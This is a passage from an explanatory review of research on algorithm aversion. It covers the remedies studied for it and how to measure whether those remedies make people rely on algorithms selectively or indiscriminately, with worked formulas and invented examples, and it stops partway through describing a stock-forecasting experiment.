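# Whether interventions that reduce algorithm aversion also increase reliance on inaccurate algorithms

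## Algorithm aversion, its remedies and the untested case of the poor algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, typically after seeing it make a mistake. Here, "algorithm" means any formula, rule or statistical model that turns data into a forecast or recommendation, from a credit score to a large neural network. Reliance is how far a person's final decision follows the algorithm's advice. Trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, as when a clerk distrusts a system but follows it because the queue is long.

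Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They treated it as a harmful error because algorithms so often forecast better than people, and ignoring a better algorithm reduces accuracy. Paul Meehl had reviewed 20 comparisons in 1954 and found that the algorithms did better. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that algorithms were 10% more accurate on average.

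Researchers have since tried many aversion-reducing interventions, meaning changes in information, interface or procedure that aim to make people use an algorithm more. They have paid much less attention to whether an intervention that makes people follow good advice also makes them follow a poor algorithm, or a good algorithm when it is wrong.

### The 2015 experiments

In the first of five experiments, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw real past students' application data, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's later performance as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same data.

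Before any money was at stake, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each one. A second watched the model make 15 forecasts, again with the true results. A third did both, and the control group did neither. Everyone then faced ten paid forecasts, worth $1 for each that landed within 5 percentiles of the truth. They had to decide in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

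People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, so people who chose their own forecasts typically gave up more than a fifth of the money. The pattern held when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. It also held when participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task in which the model's advantage was much larger and people's errors were about twice the size of the model's.

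Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts with their results, and the model did better for 610 of them. Yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to bet on the model. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even those who had seen the model do better were less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform, by a statistically significant margin.

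Loss of confidence explains much of this. In the admissions task, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had only watched the model. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after practice, although their mistakes were larger than the model's. Expectations of the model were also far too high. In one of the airline experiments, control participants thought it would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6.

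According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst has since worked with Soaham Bharti on another explanation, that people tolerate erratic human forecasts for the chance of a very accurate one. This is slightly at odds with the 2015 data, in which participants thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right and still tended to bet against it.

### The opposite preference

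People do not always avoid algorithms. As Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), the 2015 control groups, who had seen no errors, mostly chose the model. In the 2019 paper's first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, but half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The weight on advice, which runs from 0 for someone who keeps the first guess to 1 for someone who fully adopts the advice, averaged 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The person weighed 164 pounds, so following the advice more closely was bound to make guesses more accurate.

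*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 163 studies, finds that people favour AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they favour humans.

### The families of intervention

The interventions differ in what they change:

- Control over the output. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the researchers who had named the problem found that people used an imperfect algorithm more if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.
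- Reassurance about the system in general. In the experiments of *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), an explicit "learning" label, which signals that a system gets more precise over time, led people to use it more in financial and healthcare tasks.
- Explanation. A company can show its hiring managers how an algorithm weighs the characteristics of applicants.
- Information about accuracy. Experimenters can let people see, round after round, how their own forecasts and the algorithm's turned out. Filiz and colleagues found that such feedback reduced aversion, according to Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments.
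- Friction. An interface can make people commit to an answer of their own before it displays the algorithm's. Designers usually add friction to make people more careful, so it may well lower reliance.

Even by the simple test of whether people use the algorithm more, these do not all work. Irlenbusch reports that Dargnies and colleagues tried the hiring explanation and acceptance did not rise. At Tapestry, a New York fashion group, the staff who decide how many items go to which shop showed less aversion to a model they could not interpret than to one they could, according to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*

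### How large the effects are, and effects on what

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) give the broadest estimate of the interventions' overall effect in *Interaction Context is Key*, a paper for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS-58). They pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies and found an overall effect of 0.23 in reducing aversion. Changes to the interaction environment had a larger effect (0.55) than interventions aimed at the human or the algorithm. They suggest further testing of ideas such as telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and framing the task as more objective.

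An effect size of this kind is a difference between two averages, measured in units of how much individuals vary:

effect size = (average with the intervention − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically fall from their group's average. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by it puts dollars, ratings and percentages on one scale, so that a meta-analysis can combine them. (Capogrosso and colleagues report the 0.55 as *g*, the usual symbol for a version with a slight correction for small samples.) In the photograph experiment, the two labels gave averages of 0.45 and 0.30, and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so the standardized difference was 0.15 divided by 0.36, or 0.42.

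Converted back to the scale of the same task, an effect size of 0.23 would raise the weight on advice by about 0.08, and one of 0.55 would raise it by about 0.20. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person who received the intervention relies more on the algorithm half the time when the intervention has no effect. If reliance follows a bell curve, that rises to 56% at an effect size of 0.23 and 65% at 0.55. The typical remedy therefore has a modest effect. It is about as large as consumers' average reluctance towards AI, which Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) put at −0.21 in a separate meta-analysis, but the two figures pool different outcomes, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other.

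The more serious limit is that Capogrosso and colleagues pooled reductions in aversion, meaning how much more people used or accepted the algorithm. Following a wrong recommendation increases use as much as following a right one. The pooled effect therefore does not measure discrimination, which is how well a person's reliance separates right advice from wrong, or a good algorithm from a poor one. An intervention with an effect of 0.55 may have made people better judges of the algorithm or only more compliant.

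### Why more use counted as success

The ambiguity does little harm as long as the algorithm outperforms the person. In the admissions task, people persuaded by an intervention to use the model would have earned 40 cents more on average, so more use meant better results.

Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, pointed out that most experiments on estimates and forecasts gave participants no information about the algorithm's accuracy. When experimenters did give it, the algorithms were "always designed to outperform humans". Nobody had investigated how far people rely on an algorithm that humans outperform.

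Tse and colleagues' table of earlier work is slightly less absolute than that sentence. It includes a 2019 study by Longoni and colleagues in which the algorithm and a physician had the same stated accuracy, and a 2007 experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann on screening luggage by X-ray, which varied the accuracy of the advice and left participants to discover it through feedback. Participants relied more on the more accurate aid. But the table lists no study in which experimenters told participants that the algorithm was worse than people and then measured how far they followed it. Tse and colleagues tested that case themselves, using a stock-price algorithm with an average error of 18.4%, compared with about 8% for the participants.

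Irlenbusch's survey, which mainly covers experiments from 2020 to 2026, suggests the worry is practical. People in these experiments leave beneficial AI unused and also rely too much on deficient systems. He argues that we need to know how good a system was, as well as whether people used it, to judge whether their reliance was well placed.

### Two senses of "inaccurate"

A system can be poor overall. For example, a house-price app trained on sales in a large city will misprice most cottages in a remote village, and a seller there would do better to ask a neighbour.

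A system that is good overall can also be wrong in a particular case. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver whose traffic-aware GPS makes a mistake on the way to work. Many drivers would then be reluctant to use it again, although they would forgive the same mistake if they had made it themselves.

The seller should give the app little or no weight, whatever price it displays, and needs to know its track record. The driver should follow the GPS except on the mornings when it is wrong, and needs some clue about the particular route, such as a sign for a closed road, to recognize those mornings. An intervention can supply one kind of knowledge without the other. A notice that the app misses the sale price by 30% on average would help the seller, but an accurate notice that the GPS is right nine times in ten would not help the driver recognize when it is wrong.

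Both kinds of inaccuracy can produce overreliance, which is following advice that one should have rejected. Underreliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed, and the 2015 experiments measured it only at the level of the whole system. The admissions model was clearly the better forecaster, yet its ten forecasts earned an average of $1.78, which means that fewer than two in ten met the strict standard of landing within 5 percentiles of the truth. Participants had to accept or refuse all ten forecasts together, so they could not overrule the model on individual applicants. In such a design, anything that persuades people to choose the model also makes them accept its worst forecasts.

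## Telling more reliance from better-directed reliance

When people can accept or reject each recommendation, an experimenter who knows the true answers can count how often they followed right recommendations and how often they followed wrong ones. From these counts, the experimenter can tell whether an intervention made people follow more recommendations or choose better among them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) made "appropriate reliance" a goal for designers, but researchers still measure it in ways that can contradict each other.

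### Four outcomes and one formula

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the arithmetic for yes/no decisions. The AI's recommendation is right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it, so there are four outcomes:

- The person accepts right advice, and the decision is right.
- The person rejects wrong advice (a corrective override), and the decision is right.
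- The person accepts wrong advice (overreliance), and the decision is wrong.
- The person rejects right advice (a needless override), and the decision is wrong.

Let p be the AI's accuracy, h the follow rate on right advice and f the follow rate on wrong advice. Then

final accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

The first term is the share of all decisions in which the person accepts correct advice, and the second is the share in which the person rejects wrong advice. The formula works only for questions with two possible answers, because on a five-option exam question someone can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

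Some researchers treat final accuracy itself as the measure of appropriate reliance, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does for a used-car experiment, although it also reports the four outcomes separately. Final accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose an intervention raises h and f equally, by an amount d. The person now accepts more right advice, which adds p·d to accuracy, and more wrong advice, which subtracts (1 − p)·d:

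change in accuracy = p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1)·d

If the AI is right more than half the time, relying on it more raises accuracy even if the person has become no better at spotting its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow.

They also show how to recover the hidden behaviour from three figures that many papers publish: the AI's accuracy, the share of advice that people followed and their final accuracy. In terms of follow rates,

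h = (final accuracy + share followed + p − 1) ÷ 2p

One of their test cases is a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw a fixed explanation followed 86% of its advice and were 61.5% accurate. That works out to following about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. They were very slightly more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

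### Two interventions with the same accuracy

A rise in accuracy can conceal a lot, as an invented example shows. Claims handlers at an insurer decide whether each claim is genuine, with a recommendation from an AI. The insurer tries two changes to the screen. Intervention A adds a banner saying that hundreds of insurers use the system. Intervention B puts the most important document next to the recommendation so that the handler can check it.

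| | Follow rate on right advice (h) | Follow rate on wrong advice (f) | Final accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | Final accuracy if the AI is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 56% | 62.0% | 53.6% |
| Intervention A | 78% | 66% | 67.0% | 51.6% |
| Intervention B | 73% | 51% | 67.0% | 58.6% |

With the better AI, the banner gives 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.67, and the document gives 0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.67. An insurer that tested both changes on this AI would see the same five-point gain from each and might well choose the banner because it is cheaper.

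Then a flood brings in thousands of claims unlike anything in the AI's training data, and its accuracy on them is 40%. Schoeffer and colleagues exclude systems that do worse than chance from their analysis, but an AI can easily do this badly on one unfamiliar batch of cases. If the handlers don't notice and keep the same follow rates, the banner now lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The document still raises it by five, because it increases acceptance of right advice and reduces acceptance of wrong advice by the same number of points, so the gain doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy.

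So a test with only a good algorithm cannot show whether an intervention increases reliance indiscriminately, as the banner does, or selectively, as the document does. Judged by use alone, the banner would seem much more effective. The document raises the share of the better AI's advice that handlers follow from 65% to 67.5%, compared with 75% under the banner.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme invented example, in which an AI is right 70% of the time. One intervention cuts the share of advice people follow from 50% to 30%, and they then accept only correct advice. Another raises the share from 50% to 90%, and every override is then a mistake. Both interventions raise accuracy from 50% to 60%.

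Mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose that a wrongly accepted recommendation goes straight to payment, while an override triggers a manual check that limits the damage if the override was needless. Let accepting wrong advice cost K times as much as rejecting right advice. An equal rise in h and f then pays only if

p ÷ (1 − p) > K

At 75% accuracy, the limit is K = 3. If K is 5 and a needless override costs one unit, 100 decisions cost the insurer 94 units at baseline, 84 with the document and 99 with the banner, even though the banner makes handlers more accurate.

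To account for one kind of mistake being more harmful than the other, Schoeffer and colleagues use F-scores, which combine the share of accepted advice that was right with the share of right advice that people accepted. The weighting can be set to count acceptance of wrong advice more heavily. But F-scores don't directly count corrective overrides, so if someone can estimate even roughly how much harm each kind of mistake does, adding up the harm seems better.

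### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes the same two follow rates as the product of an ability and a habit. Each recommendation leaves the person with some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap, and the person accepts whatever clears a personal threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the follow rates reveal how far apart the curves are and where the threshold lies:

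sensitivity d′ = z(h) − z(f)

threshold c = −[z(h) + z(f)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a percentage to a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. c is negative when the person tends to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it.

The banner mostly lowers the claims handlers' threshold for accepting advice, from −0.31 to −0.59. It barely changes their ability to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice (d′), which goes from about 0.32 to 0.36. The document nearly doubles d′, to about 0.59, and leaves the threshold at about −0.32.

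The banner raised d′ slightly, even though it raised both follow rates by exactly ten points, because the same shift of threshold changes a rate by fewer points the further that rate is from 50%. A pure shift of threshold that took h to 78% would have taken f to 67.5%, rather than the 66% in the example. No experiment of ordinary size could detect that difference.

### Measures that use the person's first answer

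Follow rates have a weakness. A handler who would have called the claim genuine anyway, and then sees the AI call it genuine, counts as having followed the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before the advice appears and for a final answer afterwards. They leave out all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell then which of the two the person relied on. Two measures remain:

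relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines them in an appropriate reliance ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

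The ratio divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, and a higher ratio is better.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can each mislead if read alone. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the control group, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice and rely on themselves. But participants switched to right advice only 29.6% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, a ratio of 1.05. They kept most of their right answers because they tended to keep their answers whether or not they were right.

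The summary measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. Suppose the percentages in the insurance example were switching rates. The banner then has no effect on the gap between right and wrong advice, which stays at 12 points, but it slightly improves d′ and slightly worsens the appropriate reliance ratio, which falls from 1.21 to 1.18. The document improves all three measures.

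Studies can define over-reliance differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of wrong advice that people switch to, counting only cases where they first disagreed with the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of reliance measures, Raees and Papangelis (2026) instead divide by all disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 disagreements and the person switches to its answer in 10 of those 20, over-reliance is 50% by the first definition and 10% by the second. If a better AI is wrong in only 10 of the 100 and the person switches in 5 of those, the first figure stays at 50% and the second drops to 5%, although the person is no better at resisting bad advice.

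Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance and sorted them by three views of what the term means. Ten studies measure whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measure whether the technology dominates the person, for good or ill. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to right advice shows "appropriate reliance" under the first view, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. If the person and the AI are both wrong and the person doesn't change their answer, the case is over-reliance under the first view and isn't counted under the second. More of the studies report over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8).

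Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. The step also adds friction, which makes it an intervention in itself. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* defends it, arguing that paid online participants who see the advice straight away may not engage with the question, which inflates over-reliance.

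Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the case-by-case definition itself. An invented example shows the problem. An AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and a person judging independently is right in 60. Both are right in 48 cases, only the AI in 32, only the person in 12 and neither in 8. The person adopts the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, and ends up with 78 right decisions.

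About 11 of the 22 mistakes come from giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and only about 3 from rejecting right advice, so case by case the person seems to rely on the AI too much. But the person would have scored higher, at 80, by following the AI every time, and so relied on it too little.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Part of the shortfall is a reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The rest is a discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. If nothing in the invented case reveals the AI's mistakes, the two missing points are entirely reliance loss. This approach does not penalize people for missing errors that nobody could have spotted, but it requires working out what an ideal decision-maker could have known, which is much harder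 outside an experiment.

### Numerical estimates

A price or a forecast is rarely exactly right, so people can follow advice partway. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give the standard formula for the weight on advice:

weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Whether advice is worth following depends on the person's initial guess. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, participants guessed the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403. Advice of 250 would be poor, but someone who had guessed 150 should move towards it, while someone who had guessed 420 should ignore it.

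Over many estimates there is a best weight. Suppose that neither the person nor the algorithm is too high or too low on average, and let their typical errors be s and a (strictly, the standard deviations of their errors). If the errors are independent, a person who puts weight w on the advice has an average squared error of

(1 − w)²·s² + w²·a²

This is smallest where its slope, −2(1 − w)·s² + 2w·a², is zero, which gives

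best weight = s² ÷ (s² + a²)

The best weight to give an algorithm's advice shrinks as the algorithm gets worse but never reaches zero. This is because even a poor algorithm provides some information that the person lacks, and independent errors partly cancel.

Tse and colleagues' stock-price algorithm had an average error of 18.4%, compared with 8% for the participants. If those errors had been independent and of similar shape, the best weight on the algorithm's advice would have been 64 ÷ (64 + 339), or about 0.16, which would have cut the typical error from 8% to about 7.3%. Because the error curve is symmetrical around its lowest point, any positive weight below twice the best one, here about 0.32, still beats ignoring the advice.

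If people gave this algorithm a weight of 0.30, as Logg and colleagues' participants did with advice labeled as human, their typical error would be about 7.9%, marginally better than with no advice. At 0.45, the weight those participants gave to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, the error would be about 9.4%. The increase in reliance that was bound to help in the photograph task would clearly do harm here, even though it is right to give the algorithm some weight.

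Independence matters a great deal. If the errors have a correlation of r, the best weight becomes

(s² − r·s·a) ÷ (s² + a² − 2r·s·a)

The best weight reaches zero when r equals s ÷ a, which is about 0.43 in the stock-price case. An algorithm trained on the same news that investors read might well share that much of their error. A constant bias also lowers the best weight, unless the person knows about it and can subtract it.

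### When following more across the board pays

There is a good case for interventions like the banner. People often cannot tell right advice from wrong, and teaching them to may be slow or impossible. If the algorithm is usually better than they are, getting them to follow it more often will improve their decisions anyway.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on this distinction. It draws on ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it differed from theirs and was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it differed and was wrong.

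Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the AI and a person judge separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These rates were 37 and 33 points higher than among people receiving advice, so reliance rose almost as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Accuracy was higher in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, but the procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

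The exact condition follows from their model. Let q be the person's accuracy without advice, and suppose that an intervention raises the rates of switching to right and to wrong advice equally, by d. The person gains d times the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and loses d times the share in which only the person is right. The cases in which both are right count equally towards p and q, so the difference between the two shares is simply p − q:

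change in accuracy = (p − q)·d

This holds for any yes/no question, whether or not the two make independent mistakes. It is stricter than the earlier condition, which required only that the AI be right more than half the time, because its baseline is the person's own answers. If someone who is right 80% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time, and they switch to its answer ten points more often when they disagree, whether or not it is right, their accuracy falls by one point. With independent mistakes, h rises by only 2 points and f by 8, because the person disagrees with the AI on 20% of the questions it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. An intervention that increases switching equally whether the AI is right or wrong can therefore increase the follow rate much more when the AI is wrong.

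In Berger and colleagues' fake-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so each ten-point rise in switching would add 3.6 points of accuracy. For book reviews, where the AI scored 84% and people 88%, the same rise would reduce accuracy by 0.4 points.

The averages also suggest that an across-the-board increase in reliance is worthwhile but achieves perhaps a fifth of the possible gain in accuracy. Only the AI was right in about 21% of cases, and only the person in about 13%. If people had adopted the AI's answer every time it contradicted theirs, they would have gained about 14 percentage points from the right answers and lost about 10 from the wrong ones, for a net gain of 3 or 4. Adopting the AI's answer only when it was right would have added about 16.

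More switching also does more harm than good once accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.6 times as bad as rejecting right advice, because there are 21 cases of right advice to 13 of wrong advice. The AI's overall record of 77% right to 23% wrong might have suggested a threshold of more than three times.

Increasing overall reliance on an AI makes sense if the AI is more accurate than the people using it on the cases they face, if following wrong advice does about as much harm as rejecting correct advice, and if the AI stays as accurate as it was when it was tested. An employer who knows that these conditions hold may reasonably ask why a person is making the decision at all. If the person is there to catch rare errors, average accuracy is the wrong thing to maximize, because it would barely change if they missed every one.

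### Poor systems and wrong outputs

People can be good at choosing between algorithms but very bad at judging a single answer. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern anyone could detect, from systematic ones. Judging each answer separately helps only if some of an AI's errors are systematic. If they are all random, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it is better than the person on average and never when it is worse.

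The two abilities need separate measures. Comparing how often people follow a good algorithm and a poor one shows how well they discriminate between systems. Comparing h and f within the same algorithm shows how well they discriminate between its outputs.

Mixing the two can make people seem able to spot an AI's mistakes when they can't. In another hypothetical case, people follow 90% of the advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and 20% of the advice from one that is right 40% of the time. Within each system they follow right and wrong advice equally often, so d′ is zero. But if we pool 100 recommendations from each, people have followed 89 of the 130 right ones (68%) and 21 of the 70 wrong ones (30%), which gives a d′ of about 1. They would still follow 90% of the better AI's errors.

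### The experiment that would tell them apart

A proper test randomly assigns participants to a good or a poor algorithm, each with or without the intervention. The poor algorithm should be less accurate than the participants themselves, because people may still rely too little on an algorithm that is only less accurate than the good one. Each of these participants should see both correct and incorrect outputs, and another group should do the task without advice to measure how accurate people are on their own.

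The key result is the interaction, which is the difference between two effects. For systems, it is the rise in reliance on the good algorithm minus the rise in reliance on the poor one, and for outputs, it is the rise in h minus the rise in f. In the insurance example, the output interaction is 10 − 10 = 0 points for the banner and 5 − (−5) = 10 points for the document.

Researchers often test separately whether an intervention increases reliance on right advice and on wrong advice, but this does not show whether the two effects differ. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised switching to right advice by 9.3 points (p = 0.05) and switching to wrong advice by 2.4 points (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that participants had not simply relied on the AI more often. But the difference between the two effects is 6.9 points, and the published test statistics imply a standard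 error of about 6 points if the effects are independent. Explanations may well have increased switching selectively, but the result is also compatible with a general rise in switching.

Testing whether an intervention affects reliance on good and poor algorithms differently takes a large sample. A study with two groups needs about 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, the average in Capogrosso and colleagues' meta-analysis. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the intervention's effects for a good and a poor algorithm, a study needs about 2,400 participants in four groups. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants. Comparing reliance on right and wrong outputs takes fewer participants, because each one provides data on both.

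Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, came fairly close to this design. Their participants classified images without advice in one session and with advice supposedly from an AI in the next. Some received an instruction to stay sceptical and others a neutral one. The advice became much worse during the middle of the second session. Peters and Scharlau fitted a signal detection model, which let them examine the instruction's effects on under-reliance and over-reliance separately. But everyone received good advice before bad, so the effect of poor advice is mixed up with whatever people had learned by then. Assigning some participants to a poor algorithm from the start would avoid this.

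Whatever the study's design, the most useful result to publish is how often people follow each algorithm's right and wrong advice, with and without the intervention. Readers can then calculate d′, the ratio or the expected cost themselves, and see when the answer depends on which measure they choose.

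## Letting people adjust the algorithm's output

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reasoned that people avoid an algorithm they know to be imperfect partly because they can't correct the mistakes they expect it to make, so they might accept it if they could adjust its forecasts. The adjustments would often make the forecasts worse, but if they were small, the benefit of more people using a good algorithm would outweigh the damage.

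But if the algorithm is poor, getting more people to use it makes their judgments worse, and large changes to its output might help them.

### The 2018 experiments

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile scores of 20 real American high school students on a standardized maths test. They saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used, and they learned that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

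The researchers randomly assigned them to four arrangements:

- One group chose between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students, with no changes allowed. Only 32% chose the model.
- A second group had the same choice but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. 76% chose the model.
- A third could overrule the model by any amount, but only for 10 of the 20 students. 73% chose it.
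- The last group had no choice to make. They saw each of the model's forecasts and used it as much as they liked.

All three groups with some control made smaller errors and earned more than the first group. The first group did worse because fewer of its members used the model, not because they were worse at forecasting.

The second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. When they could make no changes, 47% chose to use the model. That rose to 71% when they could move its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5, and 68% when it was 2. Participants who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of only 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under those three limits. The researchers concluded that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much.

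This finding is some evidence against the idea that control increases reliance selectively. If people accepted the model because they planned to correct its bad forecasts, they should have cared how much they could adjust them, since a change of two percentiles barely reduces a typical error of 17.5. Control also increased reliance on human forecasts. In a supplementary experiment, the option to adjust by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Participants read that each source missed by 17.5 percentiles on average.

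But all of these participants were told that the algorithm had the same, fairly low error. The researchers warn that people may refuse to use a far less accurate algorithm, however much control they have over it.

The third experiment measured what control costs once people are using the model. In its first round, the researchers told 818 people how they had to use the model, and those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than those who could change them freely. In the second round, participants chose a method for themselves. The average errors were:

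| Method chosen in the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People sorted themselves into these groups, so some of the differences may reflect their skill or care. Still, the table suggests that a manager with a good model should allow small changes and forbid large ones.

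Having had control also improved people's opinion of the model. Of those who could change its forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. The model was the same for both groups. (Those who could not change it had also made no forecasts of their own, so they had no feedback to show them how large their own errors were, which may explain part of the gap.)

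Even with a good model, getting more people to use it did not always produce better forecasts. An earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. In the group that could overrule the model on 10 of 20 states, 77% chose to use it, compared with 47% of those who could make no changes, but the group's average error was no smaller. In another group, which could move every forecast by up to five ranks, 75% chose the model and the group's errors were somewhat smaller.

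### Control with a transparent model

People might care less about control if they could see how the model works. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and participants learned that the model's predictions were off by 80 on average.

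The model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so a chart can show how much a factor such as temperature adds to the prediction. Half the participants saw these charts. In both halves, some participants could not change the model's predictions, some could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could use them freely.

The option to adjust the model's output by 50 raised the share of people who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%, close to the 2018 result. With the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that the charts changed the effect of the option to adjust.

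Average errors were 128 bicycles with no changes allowed, 110 with limited changes and 100 with free use. People who saw the charts made slightly smaller errors (109 against 116), but this difference could also be due to chance, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect an effect that small. Participants saw the charts once, before they knew they would have to choose, so this was a weak form of transparency.

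Bohlen and colleagues used one model with one stated error, as the 2018 researchers had. Their result strengthens the evidence that letting people adjust a model's output increases their use of it, but does not show whether this would also happen with a model that people ought to reject.

### Which forecasts people change

Even a good algorithm produces some bad forecasts, and letting people adjust its output might at least help them fix those. Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied this in *Putting a human in the loop*. They gave 292 people in Switzerland the student task from 2018 and had them choose between equally accurate recommendations from the model and from another person. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it as much as they liked.

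Letting people adjust the model's predictions raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%. It also made the final predictions slightly less accurate, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply accepting them. But they changed the least accurate ones slightly less often, and by less. They altered 60% of the recommendations in the worst quarter, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they altered a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person.

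Participants saw the same facts as the model and got no feedback, so they could not have predicted that a student would do far better than those facts suggested. An overseer with information that the model lacks, such as a teacher who knows the student, might have done better.

### The stock-price experiment

The experiment by Tse and colleagues comes closest to testing adjustment with a poor algorithm. In December 2020, 288 students at Osaka University played financial advisers. Each saw graphs of a year of prices for unnamed US stocks, rescaled to start at 100, and forecast the price 30 days later. Payment was based on one randomly chosen forecast, which earned 1,200 yen minus 60 yen for each percentage point of error.

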